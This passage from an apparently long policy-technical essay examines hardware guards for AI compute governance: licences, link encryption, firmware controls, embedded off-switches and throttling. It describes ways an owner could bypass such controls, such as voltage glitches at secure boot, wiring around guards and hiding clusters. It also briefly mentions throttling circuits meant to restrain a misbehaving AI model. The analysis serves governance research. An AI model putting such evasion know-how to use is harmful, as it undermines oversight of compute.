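However, a licence doesn't prove that the data went through the guard. If the guard issues the licences, an attacker could keep it connected to get them and send the data over another wire. To prevent this, the accelerator has to check that each message came through the guard. At link speeds, this check requires authentication tags and a shared secret key, so premise 3 holds for encrypted links.

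A rule engine has to do much more. One example is enforcing a limit on the total computation used to train a model. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne sketch, each guard logs every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, along with the number of operations each has performed. It attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiving guard adds any accelerators missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any that appear in both logs.

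A single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The second reports a total of 3,000. If the first adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. The full log avoids this, and for a million accelerators it takes only about 30 MB. But the guard has to read and update the log as the data arrives, and stop an outgoing transfer if the accelerator does more work during the transfer than the log allowed for.

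Enforcing rules about how a model is trained requires a fuller record. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing the programs an accelerator runs might take 10 KB a second. With 100,000 accelerators, that comes to 1 GB a second, which is too much for every guard to keep its own copy for long, so the guards would have to divide the analysis.

The accelerator's record of its work might also be false. The guard can check it by repeating a random sample of the calculations and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guard should ideally be able to keep up with one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip. If it rechecks one calculation in 192, an owner who falsifies 192 calculations has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsifies 1,000 has a chance of about 0.5%. This assumes the owner can't predict which calculations the guard will check.

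A processor like this would probably fit on the accelerator's die. One compute unit out of 192 is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks, roughly the number that design calls for, would also take up about 0.5% of an H100. A general-purpose processor would need more area than a compute unit to do the same arithmetic, but even several times as much might be tolerable. GPUs also already have some general-purpose processors, with NVIDIA reportedly putting between 10 and 40 small ones on each GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider such processors especially promising for enforcing rules because the processors can directly access the chip's state.

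Premise 4 is plausible if it means that the rule engine would fit. It is much weaker if it means that anyone who trusts the accelerator to refuse plaintext should also trust it to check workloads against the rules, because a manufacturer could implement refusal well and the rule engine badly. Refusal depends on a fairly small set of circuits and some stable firmware, while a rule engine runs a larger body of software that changes with the rules and has to interpret data supplied by the person it is meant to restrain.

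At least the simplest rules can therefore move onto the accelerator. A gate can enforce an expiry date, a list of approved partners or a fixed allowance of operations. More complicated rules have to be evaluated elsewhere, but not necessarily in a guard on the data path. Petrie and Aarne describe accelerators whose firmware requires regular licences, while verification software on the host computers records what the accelerators do. Auditors would grant the next licence only if the record shows that the work so far has followed the rules.

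This arrangement has neither an external guard processor nor a rule engine on the accelerator. It reacts slowly, because a forbidden training run can continue until the current licence expires, and the host's records are only as reliable as the host is secure. But it may be a better case against the external guard than premise 4, since it requires less of the accelerator. It is not ready for use either. Ansari places hardware off-switches and on-chip metering of computation, which a limit on training would need, at the research and development stage.

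### Enforcement and verification

The argument is strongest for enforcement, which fails if accelerators work without their guards. Only a control built into the accelerator can prevent that, by disabling the accelerator when its guard is absent. An attacker who defeats this control doesn't have to defeat the guard as well, however good the guard is.

A voltage glitch is one way this could happen. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker replacing the firmware and briefly disturbing the chip's power supply as secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without protection against glitches, the check can wrongly pass. The new firmware could then leave out plaintext refusal, and how well the guard on the other end of the link was built would make little difference.

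A bypass is a much smaller problem for verification, because it leaves a gap in the receipts. An owner who wires 4,000 of 10,000 registered accelerators around their guards can account for only 60% of the capacity. Opening the enclosure can also wipe the key that signs the receipts, so the owner can't simply forge them. Verification doesn't require the accelerators to refuse anything, so premise 2 isn't needed, and premises 3 and 4, which build on it, don't apply. An external guard can therefore be useful for verification even if nobody trusts the accelerator.

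Verification is also less demanding in other ways. Petrie and Aarne explain that software running in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove what it is running, can provide evidence about past work but can't stop the owner from using other software. Even updates can be voluntary, because each attestation identifies the rules it was checked against, and a verifier who wants newer rules can reject the old ones.

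This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the guard connected and adds a second wire. The guard would go on signing receipts for a few harmless jobs, or for an idle chip, while the accelerator did its real work over the other connection, and the accounts would add up. To catch this, the guard needs a measure of the accelerator's activity that doesn't depend on the link traffic, such as its power consumption, or inspectors need to be able to see that somebody has opened the enclosure. Plaintext refusal would also help with verification here, but it is one safeguard among several.

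The other difficulty is accelerators unknown to the verifier. If the 4,000 had never been on the register, the accounts would not show that their receipts were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as violations require less computation. They report that Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the total.

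According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 4,000 H100s would fall below that threshold and could still do serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. Unguarded chips can therefore undermine a verification scheme unless someone is expecting receipts from them.

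## What existing accelerators enforce, and what can be added to them

According to premise 3, an accelerator needs protected keys, authenticated firmware and no unprotected access paths to reliably refuse plaintext. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had most of this since the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), because confidential-computing customers wanted it. But the owner can switch off the part that matters most for governance.

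### Keys and firmware

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacturing. The GPU's attestation depends on this key, which NVIDIA says is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The keys that encrypt traffic are temporary. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that these keys disappear when the GPU resets and are held in slots that the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, cannot reach.

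Hopper and Blackwell GPUs load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset. NVIDIA also lists rollback to older software among the attacks it defends against. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns Hopper users that downgrading from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is unsupported. That could mean that the chip blocks the downgrade, or only that NVIDIA won't help if it goes wrong.

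Nearly all of this rests on NVIDIA's own statements. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered public information, because only one driver module in the system is open source. The paper reports experiments on that module and speculates about the inaccessible components. The research team also reported its security findings to NVIDIA.

### Which links are encrypted

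In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the host computer. Encryption for NVLink came later.

Hopper has two confidential modes. In the single-GPU mode, GPUs can't exchange data directly. In the eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them, but the NVLink traffic is unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, and calls the design an explicit trade-off between performance and security. The reply also suggests that such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. They would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and the customer might notice the disturbance to the signal.

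These obstacles give a cloud customer some reassurance, but an owner who wires around a guard doesn't need to decode NVLink, because the GPUs do that.

Blackwell has encryption circuits for NVLink, but the software to use them came later. In its release notes for August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed only a single-GPU confidential mode for Blackwell. One user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink didn't show up. A later post confirms that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on Hopper in July 2023, so customers waited more than two years for a version that also encrypted NVLink.

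Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer this across a whole rack. A training run on 16,000 GPUs, like Meta's for Llama 3, would need 223 such racks, and the traffic between racks would need separate protection.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin NVL72 |
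|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink | Unencrypted with eight GPUs, unavailable with one | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Can the owner run it unencrypted? | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

The threat model for Hopper and Blackwell covers basic physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur's example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to record what passes through. The H100 doesn't encrypt its traffic with HBM, because it is hard to insert an interposer inside the package. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the package and does encrypt that traffic. Covering only basic attacks is sensible for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but an owner trying to escape a guard has the chip for as long as they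 like and can take it to a laboratory.

AMD's competing rack, Helios, relies on open standards, including UALink to connect accelerators. UALink's designers initially left security to other layers of the system, but later added UALinkSec, which the Synopsys encryption circuit implements. In the version that Neustadter and van der Leest describe, the chip regenerates its root key from its own physical irregularities each time the key is needed, so there is no stored key to steal.

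That would give a UALink accelerator well-protected keys, but a governance scheme must control who can obtain them. Neustadter and van der Leest also list a safety feature that keeps data protected even when nobody has loaded any keys. A customer would prefer this to a fallback to plaintext, but in arrangement C, where the guard stops a link by withholding its keys, the feature could be a loophole if the circuit can generate working keys by itself.

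### Who controls the switch

NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* is a guide for administrators of clusters that run on Kubernetes, a widely used management system. The administrator can set the mode to "on" (the default), "off" or, for Hopper's eight-GPU mode, "ppcie". One command changes the mode for the whole cluster, and another changes it for a single server. The software then resets the GPU, which resumes work in the new mode.

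Cloud tenants don't normally set the GPU's mode, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* says they need not consider the steps for configuring it. Attestation protects them, because they can withhold their data and the key to their model if the attestation report shows a problem.

In confidential computing, the customer is the one who refuses, which works because the customer has something the provider's hardware needs. A company that trains its own model on its own accelerators already has the data, the code and the chips, so nobody can refuse it. The accelerator itself would have to refuse plaintext, against its operator's wishes.

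NVIDIA's software has a somewhat similar gate. In confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until somebody sets a "GPU-ready" bit, normally after a successful attestation. But according to the release notes, users can also set the bit by hand, and it is already set in developer mode. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so a customer who checks attestation would notice. The gate stops honest users from sending their data too early. To turn it into a control on the owner, NVIDIA would have to move it from the driver into the GPU and have the GPU accept approval only from a guard or regulator.

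Confidential mode also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips, and restricts the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. In this case the owner wants to remove these protections, and can do so by turning the mode off.

Making the mode permanent wouldn't be enough either, because the owner's software helps choose the session key. If anything, NVIDIA is giving more control to the AI labs that a training rule would restrain. Its newer "confidential bare metal" option lets them operate and verify dedicated machines themselves, and shuts out the infrastructure provider.

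The existing features are much more useful for verification. A verifier can take the customer's role, ask for an attestation, and treat a missing or unsatisfactory one as a reason to investigate. The owner can still switch the mode off, but then can't produce the expected attestation without a physical attack that extracts the signing key.

VentureBeat cites a December 2025 survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so the figures for AI accelerators could be quite different.

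### The gaps that the SL5 draft identifies

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft dated March 2026, is the closest thing to an independent specification for a more secure accelerator. The SL5 Task Force wants AI labs to withstand attacks by the most capable states, which it envisions running operations with 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. Besides the exclusion of physical attacks, the task force identifies two gaps in current accelerators.

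Blackwell relies on a trusted execution environment in the host's CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. The draft would have the accelerator control its own memory isolation, so that even privileged software on the host can't override it. This may be the draft's most valuable change for governance, because the host belongs to the owner. A control that depends on the host is only as secure as the CPU's defences against an owner with physical access to it.

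The other gap is vulnerability to what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to do something forbidden. For instance, one approved program might copy secret data into shared memory, and another might send it to the host. Checking each program's signature doesn't reveal the problem. A guard has much the same problem, because a forbidden training run can consist entirely of ordinary matrix multiplications.

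The task force sees two promising answers. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the CPU and uses the accelerator's firmware to attest the sequence of tasks. The other is to merge the operations into a few large programs and verify in advance that these can't leak data, even in combination. This second approach doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it may be more complicated for the lab. Ascend-CC is more interesting for premise 4, because firmware that tracks a sequence of tasks already does a small part of a rule engine's work.

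The draft's other requirements resemble a specification for premise 3. Accelerators would keep their keys in a dedicated secure element and authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host. Tamper protection would cover the compute cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because data is unencrypted while the chip processes it.

These measures are meant to protect labs that want protection. Even so, if enough labs ask for them, manufacturers may, for commercial reasons, build most of what plaintext refusal needs. They would then still have to take the choice of approved partners away from the owner, which no lab is likely to ask for. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but lists whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question. It advises labs to approach manufacturers while a chip's architecture is still being settled, because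 hardware security features take years to develop.

### The dilemma for chips already sold

An accelerator already in a data centre can get new rules only through firmware. If firmware can make the chip refuse plaintext, it may also be able to implement the control itself, which would make an external guard redundant. If it can't, an added guard depends on its enclosure alone, as in arrangement A.

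What firmware can enforce depends on the chip generation. Hopper has no encryption for NVLink, so its firmware can't require encrypted NVLink traffic. At most it could disable NVLink and leave the GPU with its slower, encrypted link to the host. This would limit large training runs without a guard processor, but it would be crude and would also restrict many legitimate users. Blackwell and Rubin have circuits for encrypting NVLink. A software release enabled eight-GPU encryption on B200s that customers already had, so a later release might be able to make it compulsory. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see how much of the mechanism for turning encryption on or off is fixed in hardware.

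Proposals to put the control itself in firmware go back at least to Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing. A firmware update would disable the chip unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. To stop anyone using a licence twice, the chip would need to verify its firmware, prevent rollback to older versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggested the H100 had all three features, and Petrie thought existing chips with them could support licensing within a year.

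The weakness was physical attack, although Petrie thought the equipment might be expensive and the attacks hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A firmware rule that refuses plaintext has the same weakness, since a voltage glitch could remove either rule.

An external processor could still decide who gets a licence, but it wouldn't have to be on the accelerator's data links and could be in another building.

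The firmware also has to get onto the chips, and rollback protection doesn't make an owner install a new version. The manufacturer has some leverage because customers want new features, and NVIDIA already sets minimum firmware versions for its confidential modes. But an owner with a working cluster and a reason to avoid the rules could do without the new features. Attestation would reveal the old firmware to a verifier, so this is again mostly a problem for enforcement.

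Firmware updates also require the cooperation of whoever holds the signing key, which for the GPU is NVIDIA. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make an accelerator's components, so some updates might not need the main designer's help.

### Parts that could be added to a server

If the accelerator's firmware stays unchanged, the remaining option is to add hardware around it. Petrie and Aarne discuss several places for a retrofitted guard, only some of which would let it block anything.

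The simplest addition is a separate device that takes external measurements, such as power consumption. A more ambitious version would plug into a spare PCIe slot. Each tray in an NVL72 has eight slots for drives, and the operator may not be using them all. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, so a guard in one of these slots could inspect the data an accelerator is working on. However, its requests would travel through several other components, and a sophisticated owner might be able to make one of them return false data. The traffic also wouldn't pass through the guard, so it could report a violation but not stop it.

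A guard processor could also replace the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets technicians manage a server remotely. The controller has its own network connection and controls the server's power and firmware updates, so a guard in its place could shut the server down. But an owner can get around that with another power supply, and the GPU's data links don't depend on the controller.

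The network interface controller is the only one of these parts that bulk traffic between servers must pass through. Used in place of the guard processor, it can block that traffic, but it does not cover anything sent over NVLink.

Confidential computing interferes with all three replacements. It blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory, limits the management controller to health information, and stops the GPU from exchanging data directly with the NIC. The NIC then receives only what the host has prepared, possibly encrypted under the customer's keys. These measures are meant to keep a cloud provider from seeing its customers' data, but they also block a guard in the same position. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change the restriction on direct memory access, and that it might do so anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

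Researchers have also put security controllers in front of unmodified accelerators. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes one called ccAI, which uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacturing. ccAI sits between the host and the accelerator, where it filters every packet on the PCIe bus and checks that nobody has altered it. A guard would sit in roughly the same place, so ccAI is good evidence that a separate controller can check PCIe traffic without the accelerator designer's help.

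The PCIe controller works on behalf of a confidential virtual machine on the host, protecting the user from the platform, whereas a governance guard has to check the user's own software. NVLink traffic also bypasses it. And because the controller checks packets one at a time, part of a job can reach the accelerator before a later packet fails the check.

El-Hadedy's own design, WADJET, is closer to what governance needs because it doesn't trust the software that operates the accelerator. A separate authority approves each job by encrypting and authenticating the full list of settings that start it, along with a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator holds the job until it has verified all the settings and the sequence number, and rejects the job if the number isn't newer than the last. The gate then writes the approved settings to the accelerator itself.

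In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It delayed the start of each job by about 10 microseconds. One pass through the model took 210 jobs, so the gate added about 2 milliseconds per pass. The accelerator was small and built on the same chip as the gate, and a data-centre GPU would be much harder to control in this way.

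WADJET also has to be the only route to the accelerator, and El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. Resetting the gate erases its key and its record of past jobs, so the design assumes that nobody untrusted can reset it and load another key. A data-centre owner can do both unless an enclosure prevents it. ccAI and WADJET have the advantage of needing no changes to the accelerator, but an unmodified accelerator can't detect that the controller has been removed.

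### How long the changes would take

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with integrated flexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They count from the moment a manufacturer begins active work. The estimate has two parts:

- 1 to 4 years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs;
- 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, based on an analysis by Epoch AI.

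The flexHEG estimate for parts that are easy to retrofit is shorter, at two to four years.

The second stage depends on how quickly the world's total computing power grows. Suppose it doubles every year and all new chips have the guard. After three years, the old chips provide one-eighth of the total, even if none have been retired. If the total grows by only 50% a year, they still provide 30% after three years, and their share takes just over five years to fall to one-eighth. Petrie and Aarne therefore warn that slower growth would lengthen their estimate.

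FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Integrated hardware can no longer meet that date. Even a manufacturer that had started work in April 2025 would not finish until December 2028, by the shortest estimate. One that starts in December 2026 would finish between August 2030 and late 2034.

NVIDIA now releases new systems more often, but this may not bring major architectural changes to market much sooner. Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI with Rubin* quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on its "annual cadence" of new systems. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to NVIDIA's architecture takes about three years from design to release. With a new generation every year, a change begun now would miss the next two generations and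 arrive in the third.

Chips that refuse plaintext links could come sooner than a full guard, because part of the hardware already exists. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production. If firmware can make Rubin's link encryption compulsory and restrict its keys to approved partners, no new circuit is needed and only the second stage of the estimate remains. Counting from March 2026, earlier generations would fall behind the frontier between late 2028 and early 2030. Blackwell chips might not need replacing if the same update works on them. This is the optimistic case, and the firmware would still need protection from physical attacks.

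Accelerators also keep working after they are no longer useful at the frontier. H100s will still be able to train models that would have been impressive in 2024, and they will get cheaper as data centres replace them. A rule about the largest training runs would probably still work without covering these older chips, but a rule about a capability that needs less computation every year would have to cover them.

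## Guards built into the accelerator die or package

Every retrofitted guard has the same weakness, a wire on a circuit board that the owner can reach. A manufacturer could avoid this by putting the guard on the accelerator's die, or at least in its package. The main options, ordered from closest to the compute logic to farthest, are new firmware on the die's existing processors, a dedicated block on the die, a chiplet, and logic in the memory stack. They differ in what they can monitor and stop, and in which wires they leave exposed.

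### Firmware on processors already on the die

Some of the small processors on an NVIDIA GPU make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the host computer. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of it as having "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. With new firmware, it could probably read a model's weights, inspect programs from the host and block them. The signals involved stay inside the die, so the owner can't alter them with a probe on the board.

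The H100 also has counters that record its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Firmware could compare these counts with the limits in a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter computation but also the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, detailed the firmware-based licences mentioned earlier. Each licence names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 GHz. The firmware counts down as the chip works and halts the chip when the count reaches zero. Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every chip can count them, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

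To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it used. It has to store that number where the owner can't change it, and the suitable memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, a licence would have to last about 18 days for 100 bits to cover five years.

The weak point of a guard on the die is how firmware reaches the die. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate device that checks the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start. The GPU may also check the firmware itself, but the guard's protection depends at least partly on the separate device, and the owner can reach the connections between that device and the GPU.

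Placing a guard close to the compute logic also does not protect its firmware from bugs. Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of these proposals, argues that defeating a guard must be extremely costly, and that the cost should at least grow in proportion to the number of chips. A guard with an exploitable firmware bug fails this test, because an exploit that works on one chip works on all of them.

### A dedicated block on the die

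A new block can have much simpler logic, and the designer can connect it to the signals that matter. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give it access to a buffer on the data path and control of the encryption circuits, and leave the rest of the link to the manufacturer's engineers. If the block controls the NVLink and PCIe ports, it can inspect and stop all traffic entering or leaving the accelerator. It can inspect traffic between the accelerator and its memory only if the designer connects it to that path as well.

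The cables outside the package are still exposed, so the links between accelerators still need encryption. But encryption is no longer needed to force traffic through the guard, and the guard itself now rejects plaintext. It also takes up die area that, as Rohlf points out, could otherwise hold more cores.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal of this kind from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sketches a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. It could also require a current operating licence for that particular chip.

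The module makes sure that the right firmware is running, but doesn't judge workloads itself. The firmware enforces limits on use and produces attestations. This is close to premise 4 of the redundancy argument, which describes a gate and a rule engine on the same chip. CNAS found that current AI chips already had some of the necessary parts. It expected physical security to be the main difficulty and estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

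The M3 research platform, developed at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, divides a chip into tiles, each containing a processor, an accelerator or memory. A hardware gate called a trusted communication unit connects each tile to the on-chip network. By default, tiles cannot communicate with each other. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs on its own tile and sets up the permitted channels. The gates block all other communication between tiles, regardless of the software running on them.

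*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) adds a lock to the gates. Once a tile is locked, the kernel can't change its channels, although it can still shut the tile down and reset it. A tile can also reserve regions of memory that even the kernel can't read. On an FPGA prototype, these protections added less than 5% to the time needed to encrypt and hash files with accelerators. The unprotected version also had the gates, so this figure excludes any time the gates add.

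In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma measured how much space a gate needs. They laid out an 11-tile chip for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, with an AI accelerator on one tile. The gate took up 0.10 square millimetres, or 7.7% of that tile.

The AI accelerator in this design is a black box from another supplier, and Pauls and colleagues assume that it could be malicious. It still can't bypass the gate, because the gate is its only connection to the rest of the chip. In M3, the gate has to be trustworthy but the compute logic beside it does not, whereas the redundancy argument treats the whole accelerator as either trusted or untrusted. A guard can therefore be separate from the accelerator's compute logic without being on a separate chip.

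M3 is still far from a data-centre GPU. The accelerator that Pauls and colleagues used performs 32 billion operations a second, about 1/62,000 of an H100's peak. The on-chip network carries 16 bytes per clock cycle, which would be 16 GB/s at 1 GHz, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink. Asmussen and colleagues had robots, cars and medical devices in mind, and they exclude physical attacks unless the chip also encrypts its memory.

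The gates also control only which tiles communicate, not what they compute. The kernel sets up the channels, so a governance version would have to take that power away from the data centre's owner. The lock alone wouldn't do this, because an owner who controls the kernel can reset the tile and choose new channels. This is less of a problem for verification, because M3's root of trust can attest to what is running on a locked tile.

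### Embedded off-switches

The embedded off-switch in Petrie's 2025 paper spreads thousands of the security blocks described earlier across the die, so that an attacker has no single gate to target. Each block works independently and controls a simple function that the chip can't do without. When the chip is switched on, a block's usage allowance is zero, so its function doesn't work. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, which the owner normally passes to the authoriser. A licence signed for that nonce raises the allowance by a specified amount, and each operation reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its function until it receives another licence.

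The chip needs permission to keep working because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block will have a different nonce by then. Even if authorisers signed about 36 trillion licences in five years (two per day for each of 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips), the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be only about 10⁻²⁵. Unlike the 2024 firmware design, this one doesn't need permanent memory to record used licences. It also stops owners from hoarding licences, since each is valid only for the current nonce.

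The function each block controls can be very simple. It could be a circuit that adds numbers, or the packet switch mentioned earlier, which might just send a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A fault in either would ruin the chip's results, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

Most of each block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The total for 10,000 blocks is then:

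10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors on an H100 = 0.5%

This is a share of the transistors, which only roughly indicates the share of the area. The blocks also need wiring, and Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of them around the compute logic could complicate the chip's physical design.

The off-switch is a design that nobody appears to have built. It also doesn't check what a chip is used for, so a chip with valid licences will carry out a forbidden training run.

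Thousands of blocks protect well against attacks on individual blocks but much less well against a failure they all share. A stolen signing key would unlock every chip that accepts it, and a flaw in the signature circuit would affect every copy. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several block designs on the same die.

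One of the alternative designs uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. The nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50 bits. After 100 monthly licences, an owner who has saved them all knows at most 5,000 bits, or about 25 of the 50 that the next licence needs. Guessing the other 25 could take 2²⁵ attempts, which is about a year at one attempt a second. This assumes that the owner can't keep restarting the block until the nonce selects mostly known bits.

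The off-switch also creates risks for legitimate owners. A faulty block could disable a working chip, and if the authorisers lost all copies of their keys, every chip would stop permanently. Secure data centres with no internet connection may object to sending out the nonces, in case the blocks leak other data through them. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kB per chip, though 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kB.

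| | CNAS security module | Embedded off-switch | M3 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per chip | One | Thousands | One per tile |
| What they check | Firmware, software and, if required, a licence | A licence | Whether the tiles have a permitted channel |
| What they can stop | The whole chip | The essential functions they control | Communication between tiles |
| Who gives permission | Manufacturer or regulator | Holders of the signing keys | The operating system's kernel |
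| Stage of development | Outline | Paper design | FPGA prototype and chip layout |

A chip can slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that could slow a GPU by varying amounts. The circuits restrict the GPU's cache, the fast memory on the die, and together need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit.

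In simulations of NVIDIA's A100, the effect of restricting the cache depended heavily on the task. Reducing one measure of cache capacity to an eighth cut performance by 80% when a language model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating a reply. Making the cache eight times slower cut performance by 80% when the model was generating a reply, but very little when it was processing a prompt. A guard would need both controls to slow both tasks.

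Throttling would disrupt legitimate users less if a licence arrived late. It is less useful as a limit on a large developer, who could make up for an 80% loss by using five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani mainly want to restrain a misbehaving AI model, and they assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the die. Their throttle also needs a separate trigger, which they suggest could be either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority.

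### A chiplet in the package

A guard chiplet could do roughly the same job as a block at the accelerator's ports if the links run through it. The manufacturer could make it separately and perhaps use it with several accelerators. But the guard and the accelerator would then be two pieces of silicon again, and somebody might bypass the link between them.

The chip industry already has to protect such links for other reasons. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Leakage In Heterogeneous Systems*, a discussion that included NVIDIA's senior director of security architecture, describes the task as securing "lots of chips, chiplets, and the interactions between them".

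The wires between chiplets are much finer than those on a board and are inside a sealed package, so tampering with them takes better equipment. An attacker who can do it, or who diverts accelerator dies before the factory packages them with their guards, has the same opportunity as one who cuts the wires to a guard on the board. The designer therefore still has to choose between using the package as the enclosure, as in arrangement A, and pairing the two dies so that the accelerator rejects plaintext from anything else, as in arrangement B. For an H100, encrypting the NVLink traffic between the two dies would take the equivalent of another 3% of its computing power at each end, based on the earlier estimate.

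The designer could also put the circuits that drive the NVLink cables in the guard chiplet instead of the accelerator die. Without the guard, the accelerator could still compute but could not send data over NVLink, so it would depend on the guard without having to check a key. To bypass the guard, an attacker would have to manufacture a replacement chiplet and fit it inside the package. That is much harder than connecting a few wires, although a state with its own advanced chip industry might eventually manage it. The design would also have to cover the accelerator's other ports.

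### Logic in the memory stack

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of several memory layers. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, it had little or no ability to run programs, but major manufacturers such as Samsung were trying to add processors so that simple calculations could run without the data leaving the stack. A guard could use the same kind of processor.

A guard built into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory could observe the model closely, because weights and intermediate results pass through this memory. The guard could take snapshots for a later check or repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. Memory is also simpler than an accelerator and varies less between products, which should make a guard easier to reuse. Because all leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, the guard could also stop large workloads by blocking reads and writes.

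The guard would have a worse view of the network, because it would receive data from other accelerators only when that data was written to memory, and it might not be able to identify the source. An accelerator also uses several memory stacks. If it spreads a model across them, each guard has access to only part of the model, and the guards have to combine their records. They would also have to keep up with far more data than a guard on the NVLink ports.

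A guard in the memory leaves NVLink, PCIe and the connection between the memory and the accelerator die exposed. Someone with unpackaged accelerator dies could combine them with ordinary memory, unless the accelerator works only with memory that has a guard. If the accelerator encrypts its memory traffic, as the RTX PRO 6000 does, the guard could not read that traffic without the key.

The logic layers may be more useful for a simple gate, such as a block that only checks licences and doesn't need to understand the data. Petrie suggests putting some of the off-switch's security blocks there, because an attacker would find them hard to reach.

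| Placement | What it can see | What it can stop | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing processors | Programs, memory and performance counters | Individual programs or the whole chip | The firmware's route onto the die, and all external links |
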